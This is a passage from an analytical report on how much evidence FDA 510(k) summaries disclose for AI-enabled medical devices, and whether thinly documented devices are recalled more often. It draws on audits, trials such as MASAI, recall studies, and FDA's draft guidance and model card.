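FDA's definition of transparency doesn't depend on the summary either. *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public workshop that FDA held in October 2021. The agency proposed defining transparency as the degree to which a company clearly communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. Information on development and performance covers the sources of the data and the demographics of the patients.

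Participants disagreed about where this information should appear. Doctors and other healthcare providers asked for a detailed public decision summary that describes the patients in the clinical validation data. Manufacturers thought their manuals, training and feedback processes were enough, and worried about revealing proprietary information. Shick and colleagues, who work at FDA, acknowledge that much of the device information on the agency's website is written by or for manufacturers. Participants suggested that it may not be detailed enough for others to make informed decisions.

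In 2024, FDA and its Canadian and UK counterparts adopted nearly the same definition in a set of guiding principles, FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The regulators consider it good practice to describe the training and test data, known biases and patient groups that the data represent poorly. They expect users to find this information through the user interface, which includes labelling, packaging and user training as well as the screen. The principles do not mention the 510(k) summary, so a company could follow them closely in its manual even if an audit of its summary found none of this information.

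However, the regulators recognise that people may need detailed information when they decide whether to acquire a device, and a manual that arrives with the software comes too late to help with that decision.

### Trade secrets and freedom-of-information requests

Companies may keep some information from the public for legitimate commercial reasons. FDA's regulations in the eCFR define a trade secret as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its product and that relates directly to production. FDA also protects confidential commercial information, which is valuable business data of a kind that companies customarily hold in strict confidence.

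A company's method for training its model could easily qualify as a trade secret, but the number of women in the test would be much harder to classify as one. A company might still argue that detailed results are confidential commercial information. Under eCFR's *Confidentiality of information*, once FDA has classified a Class II device, data on its safety and effectiveness "shall be available for public disclosure", subject to exemptions for trade secrets and confidential information. These rules don't stop a company from publishing its own results, so secrecy is a poor explanation for a summary that omits patients' age and sex.

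Anyone who wants more than the summary can ask FDA for the submission under the Freedom of Information Act. FDA's *CDRH FOIA*, a guide from the agency's device centre, and the federal rules describe the process:

1. The requester writes to FDA's freedom-of-information office.
2. FDA normally notifies the company, which has 10 working days to object to the release of particular passages.
3. FDA removes what it considers exempt. It does this even if the company doesn't reply, and warns that a general claim that everything is confidential is unlikely to succeed.
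4. If FDA overrules an objection, it gives the company five working days' notice before releasing the records. The company can sue to prevent this, and FDA then withholds the disputed records until the case and any appeals are over.

When FDA releases a 510(k) file, it posts the file in its public database so that later readers do not have to request it again. One example is AliveCor's *Kardia Band System 510(k) Premarket Notification* (2019), the submission for a watch band that records electrocardiograms. Its pages still carry the company's "confidential" heading. FDA also released records on Apple's irregular rhythm feature in September 2020, two years after it finished reviewing the device.

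Thompson's *A Topic Based Analysis Of FDA Responses To FOIA Requests* puts the average response time across FDA at around 45 days, with large differences between a 510(k) that staff must first redact and a file they have already released. According to JD Supra's *Unpacking Averages*, many people wait more than 100 days and still do not get the records. Requesters withdrew almost 10,000 requests within the first 100 days, probably often because they learned what the search would cost.

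Researchers can use these requests to distinguish tests that were not done from tests that were left out of the summary. They could request the files for a random sample of devices whose summaries don't report results by age and sex, and count how many of the files contain those results. The process is usually too slow for a hospital that has to choose a product this month.

### One device in three documents

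Sometimes a fuller record is already public, as with FDA's De Novo decision summary for ContaCT. For Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature, three documents describe the same main study, so readers can compare them item by item.

The feature uses the optical sensor in an Apple Watch to look for signs of high blood pressure over 30 days. FDA cleared it in September 2025. Apple wrote the 510(k) summary, which FDA (2025) posted with its clearance letter. In the same month, Apple (2025) published a paper on how it developed and tested the feature. Japan's device regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), later described its own review in its *Review Summary* (2026).

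| Item | 510(k) summary | Apple's paper | PMDA's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sensitivity | 41.2% | 41.2% | 41.3% |
| Overall specificity | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.2% |
| Goals set before the study | "Exceeded", no figures | No | 30% sensitivity, 90% specificity |
| Sensitivity for stage 1 hypertension (milder) | No | 29.6% | No |
| Sensitivity for stage 2 hypertension (more severe) | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.9% |
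| Age, sex and race in the development data | Described as diverse, no figures | Yes | No |
| Age, sex and race in the main study | Almost no figures | Yes | No |
| Comparison of accuracy between groups | Ratios | Ratios, in charts only | Ratios |
| Sensitivity in each demographic group | No | No | No |
| Two-year study | Yes | No | No |
| Plan for later changes | Yes | No | No |
| Adverse events | No | No | Yes |

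This 510(k) summary is fuller than most, but it still omits several things that Apple clearly knew, such as the study's goals. A reader who learns only that the feature exceeded its goals might imagine a more ambitious target than catching 30% of people with hypertension. The specificity goal was more demanding, and the result passed it narrowly, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 90.6%.

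Apple's paper fills other gaps. The feature notified 90 of 304 people with stage 1 hypertension, so someone with this milder form is more likely to get no notification than to get one. The paper also gives the study's demographics, but at least one of its percentages for women must be wrong. It reports that women made up 43.1% of all 2,229 participants (about 961) and 54.5% of the 1,863 in the main analysis (about 1,015), even though the second group was part of the first.

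The paper omits a less favorable result that appears in the 510(k) summary. In a two-year study with six separate 30-day periods, specificity was 86.4%, which suggests that about 14% of people without hypertension eventually received a false notification, compared with 8% in the 30-day study.

The documents give ratios that compare one demographic group with another, after adjusting for differences such as age and weight, but none gives the sensitivity in each group. Apple's charts also include unadjusted ratios, which can only be calculated from the sensitivity in each group, so Apple must have had those figures.

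The missing figures matter for Asian users. The 510(k) summary and Apple's paper both describe the feature's performance in Asian participants as "on par" with that in others after adjustment. But in the 510(k) summary's table, the adjusted sensitivity is 1.42 times as high in non-Asian participants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 2.35. That interval is compatible with no difference, but also with a sensitivity more than twice as high in non-Asian people. If readers knew how many Asian participants had hypertension and how many the feature notified, they could see how little evidence there was.

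Apple had, then, done the work behind most of the items missing from the summary. It says it ran the study to support submissions to regulators, so FDA had probably seen the goals and the stage 1 results, although this cannot be confirmed from the public documents. But Apple is not a typical company. It sells to the public in many countries and has good reason to publish a polished paper. A small company that sells one program to American hospitals may have no paper or foreign regulator's review to supply what the summary leaves out.

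### How much companies publish elsewhere

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined how much companies disclose, in all their public material, about 14 AI products for radiology on sale in Europe, all in Class IIb, a medium-to-high risk category. In January 2023, the researchers searched company websites, open-access articles with at least one author from the company, an independent catalogue of radiology AI and EUDAMED, the European database of medical devices. They answered 55 questions about each product, giving one point for full information, half a point for partial information and none if they found nothing.

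The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points, with a median of 29.1%. Most of the difference came from whether a product had an article. The four products without one scored between 6.4% and 11.8%, while the other ten scored at least 22.7%.

| Information available, at least in part | Products out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Performance results | 10 |
| Comparison with a human expert | 8 |
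| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Performance across demographic groups | 5 |
| Performance compared between sites | 4 |
| When the company collected the training data | 3 |
| How the company monitors potential bias | 0 |

Publication elsewhere is therefore a good explanation for many missing accuracy figures, but a weaker one for missing information about training data or patient groups. Most of the products had no public information on either, even in articles or on websites.

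The search could have missed some material, because Fehr and colleagues spent at most 10 minutes on each company's website, excluded paywalled articles and left out independent studies. They also point out that companies may have shown regulators and customers much more than they made public. One researcher did all the scoring. The total score gives a question about data-protection certificates the same weight as one about accuracy, so the counts for individual questions are more useful to a hospital.

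One of the 14 products was Transpara, the breast cancer program whose 510(k) summaries gave no test methods for two of its three updates. Fehr and colleagues found nine articles on it, more than on any other product. The articles included a warning that Western populations were overrepresented in the training data, which might explain why the program performed worse in an Asian setting. A radiologist who read only the summaries for those two updates would have badly underestimated how much evidence existed.

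But an article may describe a version that the company no longer sells, so a hospital may not be able to learn from it how well the current version works. Fehr and colleagues could not tell whether the information they found applied to the latest software.

Companies can also decide not to publish. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers products for analysing eye images, found no public peer-reviewed evidence for about a fifth of them. The reviewers caution that some manufacturers do not publish the studies they send to regulators. They add that research is expensive, especially for small companies, and that companies may have little incentive to do more than regulators require. Only about a third of the studies they found were independent of the manufacturer.

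User manuals are another possible source, but buyers have to find them. Wald (2023) reports that the American College of Radiology (ACR) collects instructions for use in its online catalogue of AI products. ACR also asks companies for details such as the age range of test patients and the scanner models used in testing. Companies that provide these details get a badge on their listing. ACR notes that participation is voluntary, so a missing badge might mean that a company has something to hide or that it did not fill in the form.

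Registration in EUDAMED, Europe's device database, was not yet compulsory when Fehr and colleagues did their search, and only four of the 14 products were in it. Registration became compulsory for new devices in May 2026, which should make products easier to find. But the entries that Fehr and colleagues read contained nothing on how companies had designed or developed the devices, and almost nothing on testing.

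The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024. It will require companies to give users of high-risk AI systems instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Because the instructions go to customers, hospitals may learn more about a device without the public record becoming more detailed. The 2023 scores are a reasonable baseline for measuring any improvement, but they no longer describe the current market.

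### What a hospital can infer from a silent summary

Silence in a summary is weak evidence that a company did poor work. The audits measure disclosure, and a company can omit results it certainly has, as Apple's summary shows. AuntMinnie quotes the researchers who found that only three of 1,357 devices had been tested on patient outcomes as saying that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", since the agency also has ways of checking devices that the public cannot see.

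The audits also don't compare AI devices with devices that lack AI, a limitation that Lunde acknowledges for the count of 1,357. If summaries for ordinary scanners and heart monitors omit just as much, the cause is probably the rule on 510(k) summaries rather than anything particular to AI companies. That would affect who should fix the problem, but a hospital that needs the missing figure still wouldn't have it.

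At FDA's workshop, healthcare providers said they would like to trust AI medical devices without an in-depth review. That is reasonable for some questions. For example, a hospital can leave it to FDA to check whether a company followed sound software engineering practices, because the answer is the same for every buyer.

By contrast, the importance of accuracy in patients over 80 depends on how many such patients the hospital treats and what happens to those the program misses. FDA may have seen the result and found it acceptable for clearance, but it did not judge whether the result was good enough for this hospital. A hospital that can't see the figure can't use it to decide which patients need a second check, even if the company's study was excellent.

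A hospital can find out why a result is missing most quickly by asking the company before buying. A company that has results by age can send them, with the number of sick patients in each group, far faster than a freedom-of-information request would produce them. If the company cannot or will not send them, the hospital still won't know whether the analysis was done, but it should plan as if it wasn't. Large hospitals may have staff who can make such requests and judge the answers. Smaller ones often depend on what is already public, so they lose the most when a company leaves results out of the public summary.

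## Do cleared devices with little public evidence turn out worse?

If devices whose summaries report little evidence failed more often than others, a hospital could use the summary as a rough test of quality, whatever the reason for the missing evidence. Researchers have looked for this pattern in trials that measure patient outcomes and in records of recalls and injuries after sale. There are too few trials to compare groups of devices. Companies have recalled devices without a reported clinical study about three times as often as devices with one, but much of that difference may be due to hardware in some of the devices.

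### Trials of patient outcomes

Lunde's team looked for trials of the 1,357 AI-enabled devices on FDA's list in December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%), peer-reviewed publications for 12 and tests of patient-centred outcomes for three (0.2%). To count as patient-centred, a trial had to have a main endpoint that directly affects patients, such as death, stroke, readmission or the ability to carry out daily activities. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was accuracy or another substitute measure.

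These figures depend heavily on how the team searched. The team used a program to collect links to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of trials, from FDA's 510(k) pages. The team then searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for publications that cite those trials' registry numbers. In a separate PubMed search, the team combined device and company names with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".

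This method can easily miss a trial that began after FDA cleared the device, or one that a summary describes without its registry number. The researchers acknowledge they could not read every summary in full and did not systematically look for unregistered studies.

Other counts suggest that the search missed a lot. Windecker and colleagues found prospective data in 53 of 903 summaries. An audit of 521 authorisations, covered in AuntMinnie's *Commercial AI devices lack clinical validation, study finds*, found prospective validation for 148 and randomised trials for 22. The gap is even larger for publications. Lin and colleagues found related papers for 272 devices, while Lunde's team found them for 12 in a set about twice the size. But Lin and colleagues accepted any paper that analysed a device's performance, and Lunde's team counted only papers tied to registered trials, so it would be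 wrong to quote 12 as the number of devices with published evidence.

The figure of three devices is probably too low as well, but a better search is unlikely to show that many devices have had a trial of patient outcomes. Even if the true number were ten times as high, only 2.2% of the devices would have one. The share would be somewhat higher if the total excluded devices that don't need a mortality trial, such as software that positions a patient in a scanner, and counted all versions of a product as one device. The list counts each new version separately, so a trial of one version leaves the others looking untested.

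### A large trial that the search missed

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested the breast cancer program Transpara. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, Transpara sorted the mammograms by whether one or two radiologists would read them, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

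MASAI is in the registry, but it does not seem to be among the 34 trials. Lunde's team lists no trial held in a single country outside the United States, so MASAI could be included only if they misclassified it. Their search probably missed it because FDA's page for the version in the trial, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2021), has no link to the registry. FDA cleared that version on 2 June 2021, seven weeks after the first women joined the trial, so the summary could not have included the results.

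The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if its rate was at most 20% higher. The upper limit of the confidence interval is 18% higher, which narrowly meets that standard.

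ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026), a post by Transpara's maker, presents the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because its confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The difference was about 11 cancers between two groups of roughly 53,000 women each. The sensitivity results are stronger. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, at the same specificity and with less reading by radiologists. Hospitals in the United States usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so they can't assume they would see the same benefit.

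Transpara also illustrates why a summary with little detail is an unreliable sign of a poor product. Its summaries left out the test methods for two updates.

### Faster treatment and patient recovery

A trial can also show that a device improves care without showing that patients recover better. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues tested Viz.ai's stroke software at four Houston-area hospitals. They switched on its alerts at one hospital after another, in random order except that the academic hospital came last. This design helps separate the software's effect from the gradual improvements that hospitals make anyway.

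Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, treatment began about 11 minutes sooner once a hospital had the alerts. The researchers found no difference in how many patients could live independently afterwards. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but that comparison wasn't adjusted for differences between the patients, and starting treatment 11 minutes sooner is very unlikely to explain such a large fall. The earlier group had nine blockages of the basilar artery, which are often fatal, while the later group had two. The later group's first brain scans also looked slightly better.

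The trial included only patients who had the procedure, so it can't show whether the software found strokes that doctors would otherwise have missed. It also wouldn't count as a test of patient outcomes under the rules Lunde's team used, because its main endpoint was time to treatment. But a hospital considering this software would learn more from the trial than from another study of stored scans.

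### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Recalls are more common than outcome trials, so researchers can use them to compare hundreds of devices. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked 950 devices against FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events across 60 devices (6.3%), counting each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event.

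The model adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If companies recalled 3% of devices with reported validation, they would recall about 8% of otherwise similar devices without it.

Lee and colleagues also found that 79 of the 182 recall events (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. The Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* wrongly describes this as twice the recall rate. The 43.4% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and only about 3.4% of the devices were recalled within a year of clearance. Lin and colleagues report that AI-enabled devices have a lower recall rate than other 510(k) devices.

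The high share of early recalls may partly reflect how new the devices are. FDA cleared many of the 950 devices shortly before the study, so there had not yet been time for late recalls. If companies recalled 1% of devices every year, regardless of age, a tenth of the recalls in a group followed for ten years would come in the first year, compared with half in a group followed for two years.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked recalls through August 2024 for the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied. By then, companies had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%), half of them within about 15 months of authorisation.

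| Clinical performance study, according to the summary | Devices | Recalled | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Judging by the last row, most companies that don't say whether they did a clinical study may not have done one. If most had, we might expect their recall rate to be close to 2.6%, but it is much closer to the rate for companies that state they did no study. The figure is imprecise because it is based on 13 recalls, and the two groups may have similar rates for another reason, such as the kinds of device they contain.

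The two studies draw on nearly the same devices, summaries and recalls, so they should not count as independent confirmations. Even so, Lee and colleagues found 60 recalled devices and Ren and colleagues found 43. Lee and colleagues used a later cut-off and included 47 more devices, which can explain some of the gap, but the teams probably also used different rules for matching recalls to devices.

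### Why the link weakens after adjustment

After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices whose summaries did not state whether there was a clinical study were recalled at a 39% higher rate than devices with a study (hazard ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.84 to 3.52). The data are compatible with anything from a 16% lower rate to one about three and a half times as high.

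The model also estimates the chance of a recall within a year for a typical radiology device that includes hardware and has no reported safety problems. The estimate is 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if it's unclear from the summary whether there was one. All three intervals extend from below 2% to above 12%.

The article nevertheless calls missing information one of the most significant factors in recalls. It can do so because the researchers set a lenient threshold. Their Bayesian method assigns a probability to each possible size of an effect, and they reported a higher risk whenever the probability that the hazard ratio was above 1 was at least 80%. That leaves up to a one in five chance that there is no increase. The conventional standard, a 95% interval entirely above 1, requires a probability of at least 97.5%.

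Only two of the 11 associations the article lists have intervals that exclude 1. In one of them, devices that combine software with a physical device had a hazard ratio of 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66) compared with software alone. The crude recall rates were 12.1% for devices with hardware (29 of 239) and 2.1% for software-only devices (14 of 664).

Hardware failures can create a misleading link between missing clinical studies and recalls. An MRI scanner with AI that sharpens its images may not need a clinical study to show substantial equivalence. It also has a moving table, cables and cooling equipment that can break. If many devices without a study are machines like this, that group will have more recalls even if nothing is wrong with the algorithms.

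How much of the gap this could explain depends on how unevenly hardware is distributed between devices with and without a reported study. The next table assumes that a clinical study has no effect on recalls and that recall rates are 12.1% with hardware and 2.1% without it. It combines devices whose summaries report no study with those whose summaries don't indicate whether there was one.

| Share with hardware: study reported | Share with hardware: no study reported | Expected recall rate: study reported | Expected recall rate: no study reported |
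|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 26% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 15% | 41% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 54% | 2.6% | 7.5% |

The actual rates were 2.6% and 7.5%, as in the last row. Hardware could explain the whole gap only if about one in 20 devices with a study included it, compared with more than half of the others. That seems too extreme, because plenty of devices with hardware have clinical studies, including the skin-cancer detector DermaSensor. A split like the one in the middle row is more plausible and would explain about half of the gap.

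Comparing software-only devices with and without a study would provide little evidence yet, because there were only 14 recalls among them. If half of these devices had a study and the other half were recalled twice as often, one would expect about five recalls in the first half and nine in the second. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their odds ratio of 2.8 could be inflated in the same way. Hardware may also explain their finding that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recalls, since large public companies make many of the scanners. These companies also have more customers who can notice a fault. The researchers instead suggest that pressure from investors leads public companies to launch products too quickly.

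On the other hand, the adjusted ratio of 1.39 may be too low. Ren and colleagues' model shrinks weak effects towards zero, which reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a finding. It also adjusts for problems that users and companies reported after the device went on sale. Skipping a clinical study can lead to such problems, which can then lead to a recall, so adjusting for them removes some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

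Some of the reported problems are also close to being recalls themselves, because the researchers counted European field safety notices, in which companies announce corrections to their devices. A company that corrects a fault in Europe will often recall the same device in the United States, so these notices predict recalls, as expected. This was the other association with an interval that excluded 1.

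Devices without a clinical study have a crude recall rate three times that of devices with one, but the true difference is probably smaller and could be zero. A hospital therefore has reason to ask more questions about a device without a clinical study, but not enough evidence to conclude that the device is worse.

### What companies recall

Companies recall AI-enabled devices for many reasons unrelated to AI. Lin and colleagues found 113 recalls of 40 devices among the 691 they studied, and describe an example for each of the 40. One device had a battery that ran down too soon, and another had a probe handle that could crack. Two had faulty locking mechanisms that prevented scanning. In two others, lubricating grease could cause spots or lines on images of the head. Another two had faulty laboratory probes or a faulty tilting mechanism. For 11 of the 40 devices, the article lists only failures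 of this kind.

Lin and colleagues attribute 85 of the 113 recalls (75%) to software, but most of their examples are ordinary software faults. Some programs could not start promptly, one could bring up another patient's scan during a comparison, and others could show images flipped. These faults can be dangerous, because a surgeon who relies on a flipped image may operate on the wrong side. However, they don't show how well the AI model recognises disease.

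Only one of the 40 examples clearly describes software with low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment. A few others, such as incorrect measurements, could involve the model or the code around it. The total may include more failures of this kind, because some devices had many recalls (one had 27) and the article gives only brief examples.

Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, compared the root causes that FDA's data record for different kinds of device:

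| Recalls of | Number of recalls | Share with a software cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled 510(k) devices | 162 | 46% |
| Software-related 510(k) devices | 9,639 | 39% |
| All 510(k) devices, without the AI-enabled ones | 43,100 | 9% |

AI-enabled devices therefore resemble other devices that depend on software. The 39% is probably somewhat too high for a fair comparison, because the researchers selected that group partly by searching for the word "software" in the recorded causes. Companies were still investigating another 23% of the recalls of AI-enabled devices.

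"Software design" was the most common cause of recalls for AI-enabled devices, accounting for 68. The category doesn't distinguish between a model that misses tumours and a program that sends results to the wrong patient's record. The analysis of a recall's cause comes mainly from the manufacturer, and according to Chen and colleagues, FDA's role is to check that the company's reasoning makes sense.

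Lee and colleagues sorted recalls differently and put 109 of the 182 events under diagnostic or measurement errors. This category describes what went wrong with the result, so it can include errors that the algorithm didn't cause, such as those from grease that leaves spots on an MRI image.

### Reports of injuries

FDA's database of adverse events, MAUDE, adds little to the comparison. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports for 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Companies had recalled 14 of those 36 devices (39%), compared with 26 of the other 655 (4%). This difference is roughly what one would expect, because a single fault can produce both a report and a recall, and widely used devices have more chances of both.

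A count of reports can also understate the number of events. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study of summary reports, which companies use to combine several events in one report. FDA said in 2019 that it had ended its main programme for such reports, but it continued to allow them through exemptions it never made public. In 11% of the summary reports, the company wrongly stated that there was only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

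These figures cover medical devices in general, but one report about an AI-enabled device can also represent many events. Ren and colleagues found that 552 of the 903 AI-enabled devices were eligible for a scheme that lets companies group certain malfunctions into one report.

The most serious allegations in 2026 concern TruDi, the navigation system for sinus surgery. Reuters found that FDA had received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since the company added machine learning in 2021. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head.

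Two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas and blame the AI. One suit alleges that Acclarent, which sold TruDi, set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link with the system or its AI.

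The increase in reports is large enough to justify an investigation, although publicity can also lead more people to file them. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations, so the two strokes are weaker evidence of a general fault than two cases from different surgeons would be.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them (8%) mention software, algorithms or programming. In one, the writer complained that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, labelled fetal structures wrongly. Samsung Medison, which owns the program, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue".

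Another 16 reports describe Medtronic's implanted heart monitors allegedly failing to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic says it reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that no patient was harmed. It attributes some of the other cases to problems displaying the data, and told FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. It declined to explain each case fully.

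If Medtronic is right, a simple count of reports would exaggerate the algorithm's failures sixteenfold. Outsiders have little chance of finding out whether the company is right, because it has the data needed to check.

### Recalls as a measure of an algorithm

A recall is reasonably good evidence that a company found a specific fault and had to correct it. A hospital can learn something useful about the company's engineering and quality control from several recalls of one product, especially if the same fault keeps coming back.

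Recalls are much weaker evidence about accuracy, because users rarely notice a loss of sensitivity, especially if the company never published a figure to compare with. The devices with the least public evidence could therefore be the least likely to be recalled for poor accuracy, which would hide part of any link between missing evidence and poor performance.

The number of recalls also depends on how carefully a company checks its product. Suppose two companies sell equally accurate programs. One retests its program every month, finds an error in older patients and issues a recall. The other never checks and has no recalls. A hospital that chose by recalls alone would pick the second company. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so their count misses some corrections.

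A more direct test would be to run competing products on the same scans, from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and see whether the products with more detailed summaries are more accurate. If 20 products with detailed summaries missed 10% of tumours on average and 20 with thin summaries missed 15%, that would be evidence that missing information predicts worse performance. None of the recall studies measures accuracy this way. Radiology would be the easiest place to start, because researchers have already published hundreds of outside tests of commercial products. They would have to check that each test and summary describe the same version of the product.

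## What would make clearance a better guide?

It is still unclear whether devices with little public evidence are worse, but a hospital can't judge a device on results it hasn't seen. FDA, members of Congress and researchers have suggested ways to publish more of those results or to make companies collect more of them. Some proposals would require little more than a few extra pages in the summary, while others would require years of trials.

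| Proposal | Gap it would narrow | Main cost | Would it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's draft guidance and model card | Missing facts about data, accuracy and monitoring | Extra analysis and writing | No, even once final |
| A standard section on trustworthiness in summaries | Summaries with no evidence on most principles | Extra writing, sometimes new tests | Only if FDA made it a rule |
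| Staged trials | Few tests on new patients | Money, and later access to useful devices | Only if FDA or Congress required them |
| Clearances that lapse without new data | Little evidence from after the sale | Follow-up studies and repeat reviews | Yes, but Congress would probably have to act |
| Local tests by hospitals | Unknown accuracy in a hospital's own patients | Staff time and data | Only through the purchase contract |

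### What FDA asks for in its draft guidance

The most detailed proposal is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft advice on what companies should submit for an AI-enabled device under any of the three routes to market. Companies would describe the device, its user interface and its labelling, assess its risks, and explain how they managed their data, developed the model and validated it. They would also test the device's cybersecurity, because an attacker could, for example, bias the model by tampering with its training data.

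Much of this would stay in the confidential submission. For the public summary, FDA recommends that companies:

- state that the device uses AI and explain what the AI does;
- name the type of model and its limitations;
- give the size and source of the training and test data, and compare the patients in them with the intended patients;
- explain how they kept the test data independent of the training data;
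- describe the statistical uncertainty of the device's predictions;
- describe how they will update and maintain the model, where this applies.

A hospital would learn far more about where the data came from if a summary followed this list than it does from most summaries now. However, the list does not include accuracy for each patient group.

Companies could ignore the list, because FDA says "should" in its guidance means a recommendation. But the agency already has some power to require this information. The federal rule lets it ask for more than the headings the rule lists, and under the draft, a summary must include enough detail about the AI to explain FDA's decision. Reviewers could probably get much of what is on the list without a new rule by asking companies to amend thin summaries before clearance. This would be the easiest improvement to make, at least for companies that already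 have the results.

One large gap in the draft is that a company can still file a 510(k) statement instead of a summary. FDA recommends that such a company include the same information in its submission, but readers would have to write to the company to get it.

The other gap is monitoring. Under a good plan, as FDA describes it, the company tracks changes in patients, disease prevalence, input data and users' behaviour, corrects problems promptly and tells users what it found. But FDA generally does not require such a plan for a 510(k), the route nearly all AI-enabled devices take, unless the special controls for that type of device require one.

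### The model card, field by field

FDA suggests that companies organise the public information in a model card, a short standard description of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Both the card and its format are optional. The table compares the card's main fields with the closest figures from the audits.

| Field on the card | Closest item in the audits | Summaries that report it | Audit |
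|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with confidence intervals | Sensitivity | 24.0% | Lin and colleagues |
| Size of the test data | Sample size | 46.7% | Lin and colleagues |
| Sources of the test data and the equipment used | Number of sites | 18.4% | Lin and colleagues |
| Sources of the training data | Traceability, which includes data provenance | 3.9% | Salih and colleagues |
| Known biases and failures | Assessment of bias | 8.7% | Lin and colleagues |
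| Patient groups the data represent poorly | Race or ethnicity, 2024 devices | 15.5% | Almarie and colleagues |
| Possible risks | Risks to health | 6.1% | Lin and colleagues |
| Monitoring and updates | A change control plan, 2024 devices | 16.7% | Almarie and colleagues |

The card's other fields would solve smaller problems. One gives the version of the device, so a reader could check whether a published study tested the same one. Another gives the reference standard, which is how the company decided who had the disease. The card also has room for trial numbers and published studies, which would make it much easier for researchers to link a device to its evidence.

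However, the card has no separate field for accuracy by patient group or for the decision threshold. The "known biases" field is a poor substitute for accuracy by group, because a company that never compared its device's accuracy in men and women knows of no bias between them and can truthfully leave the field blank. FDA could fix both problems by adding a small table that gives the threshold the device uses and, for each group, the number of sick patients and how many of them the device found at that threshold.

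The FDA cites research showing that model cards can increase users' trust and understanding. But greater trust helps patients only if the card also makes users more cautious about devices that perform poorly, and a card with few numbers might not do that.

### FDA's sample summary

The draft also contains a sample 510(k) summary for an invented program that screens electrocardiograms (ECGs) for "Disease X", an abnormal thickening of the heart wall. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, shows who has the disease. The imaginary company trained its model on 30,000 patients from two hospital networks and tested it on 25,000 patients from five health systems.

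On the test data, the program has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%. The sample explains these figures in plain language. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the program correctly flags about 168 of them and wrongly flags about 136 of the other 800. Separate tables give its sensitivity and positive predictive value by race, age, make of ECG machine and hospital. Very few real summaries are nearly this detailed.

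Companies may well copy the sample, so its mistakes matter. Its table comparing the new program with the predicate lists sensitivities of 87% for the program and 82% for the predicate. But the 87% comes from data the company used while developing the model. On the independent test data, the program's sensitivity is 84%, within the predicate's confidence interval of 78% to 85%. The sample describes the new program as better, but the independent result does not clearly support this.

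The sample also labels the two training networks "Hospital A" and "Hospital B" and the five test sites A to E, so a reader can't tell whether two of the test sites also supplied training data. If they did, only the other three would show how the program performs at new sites.

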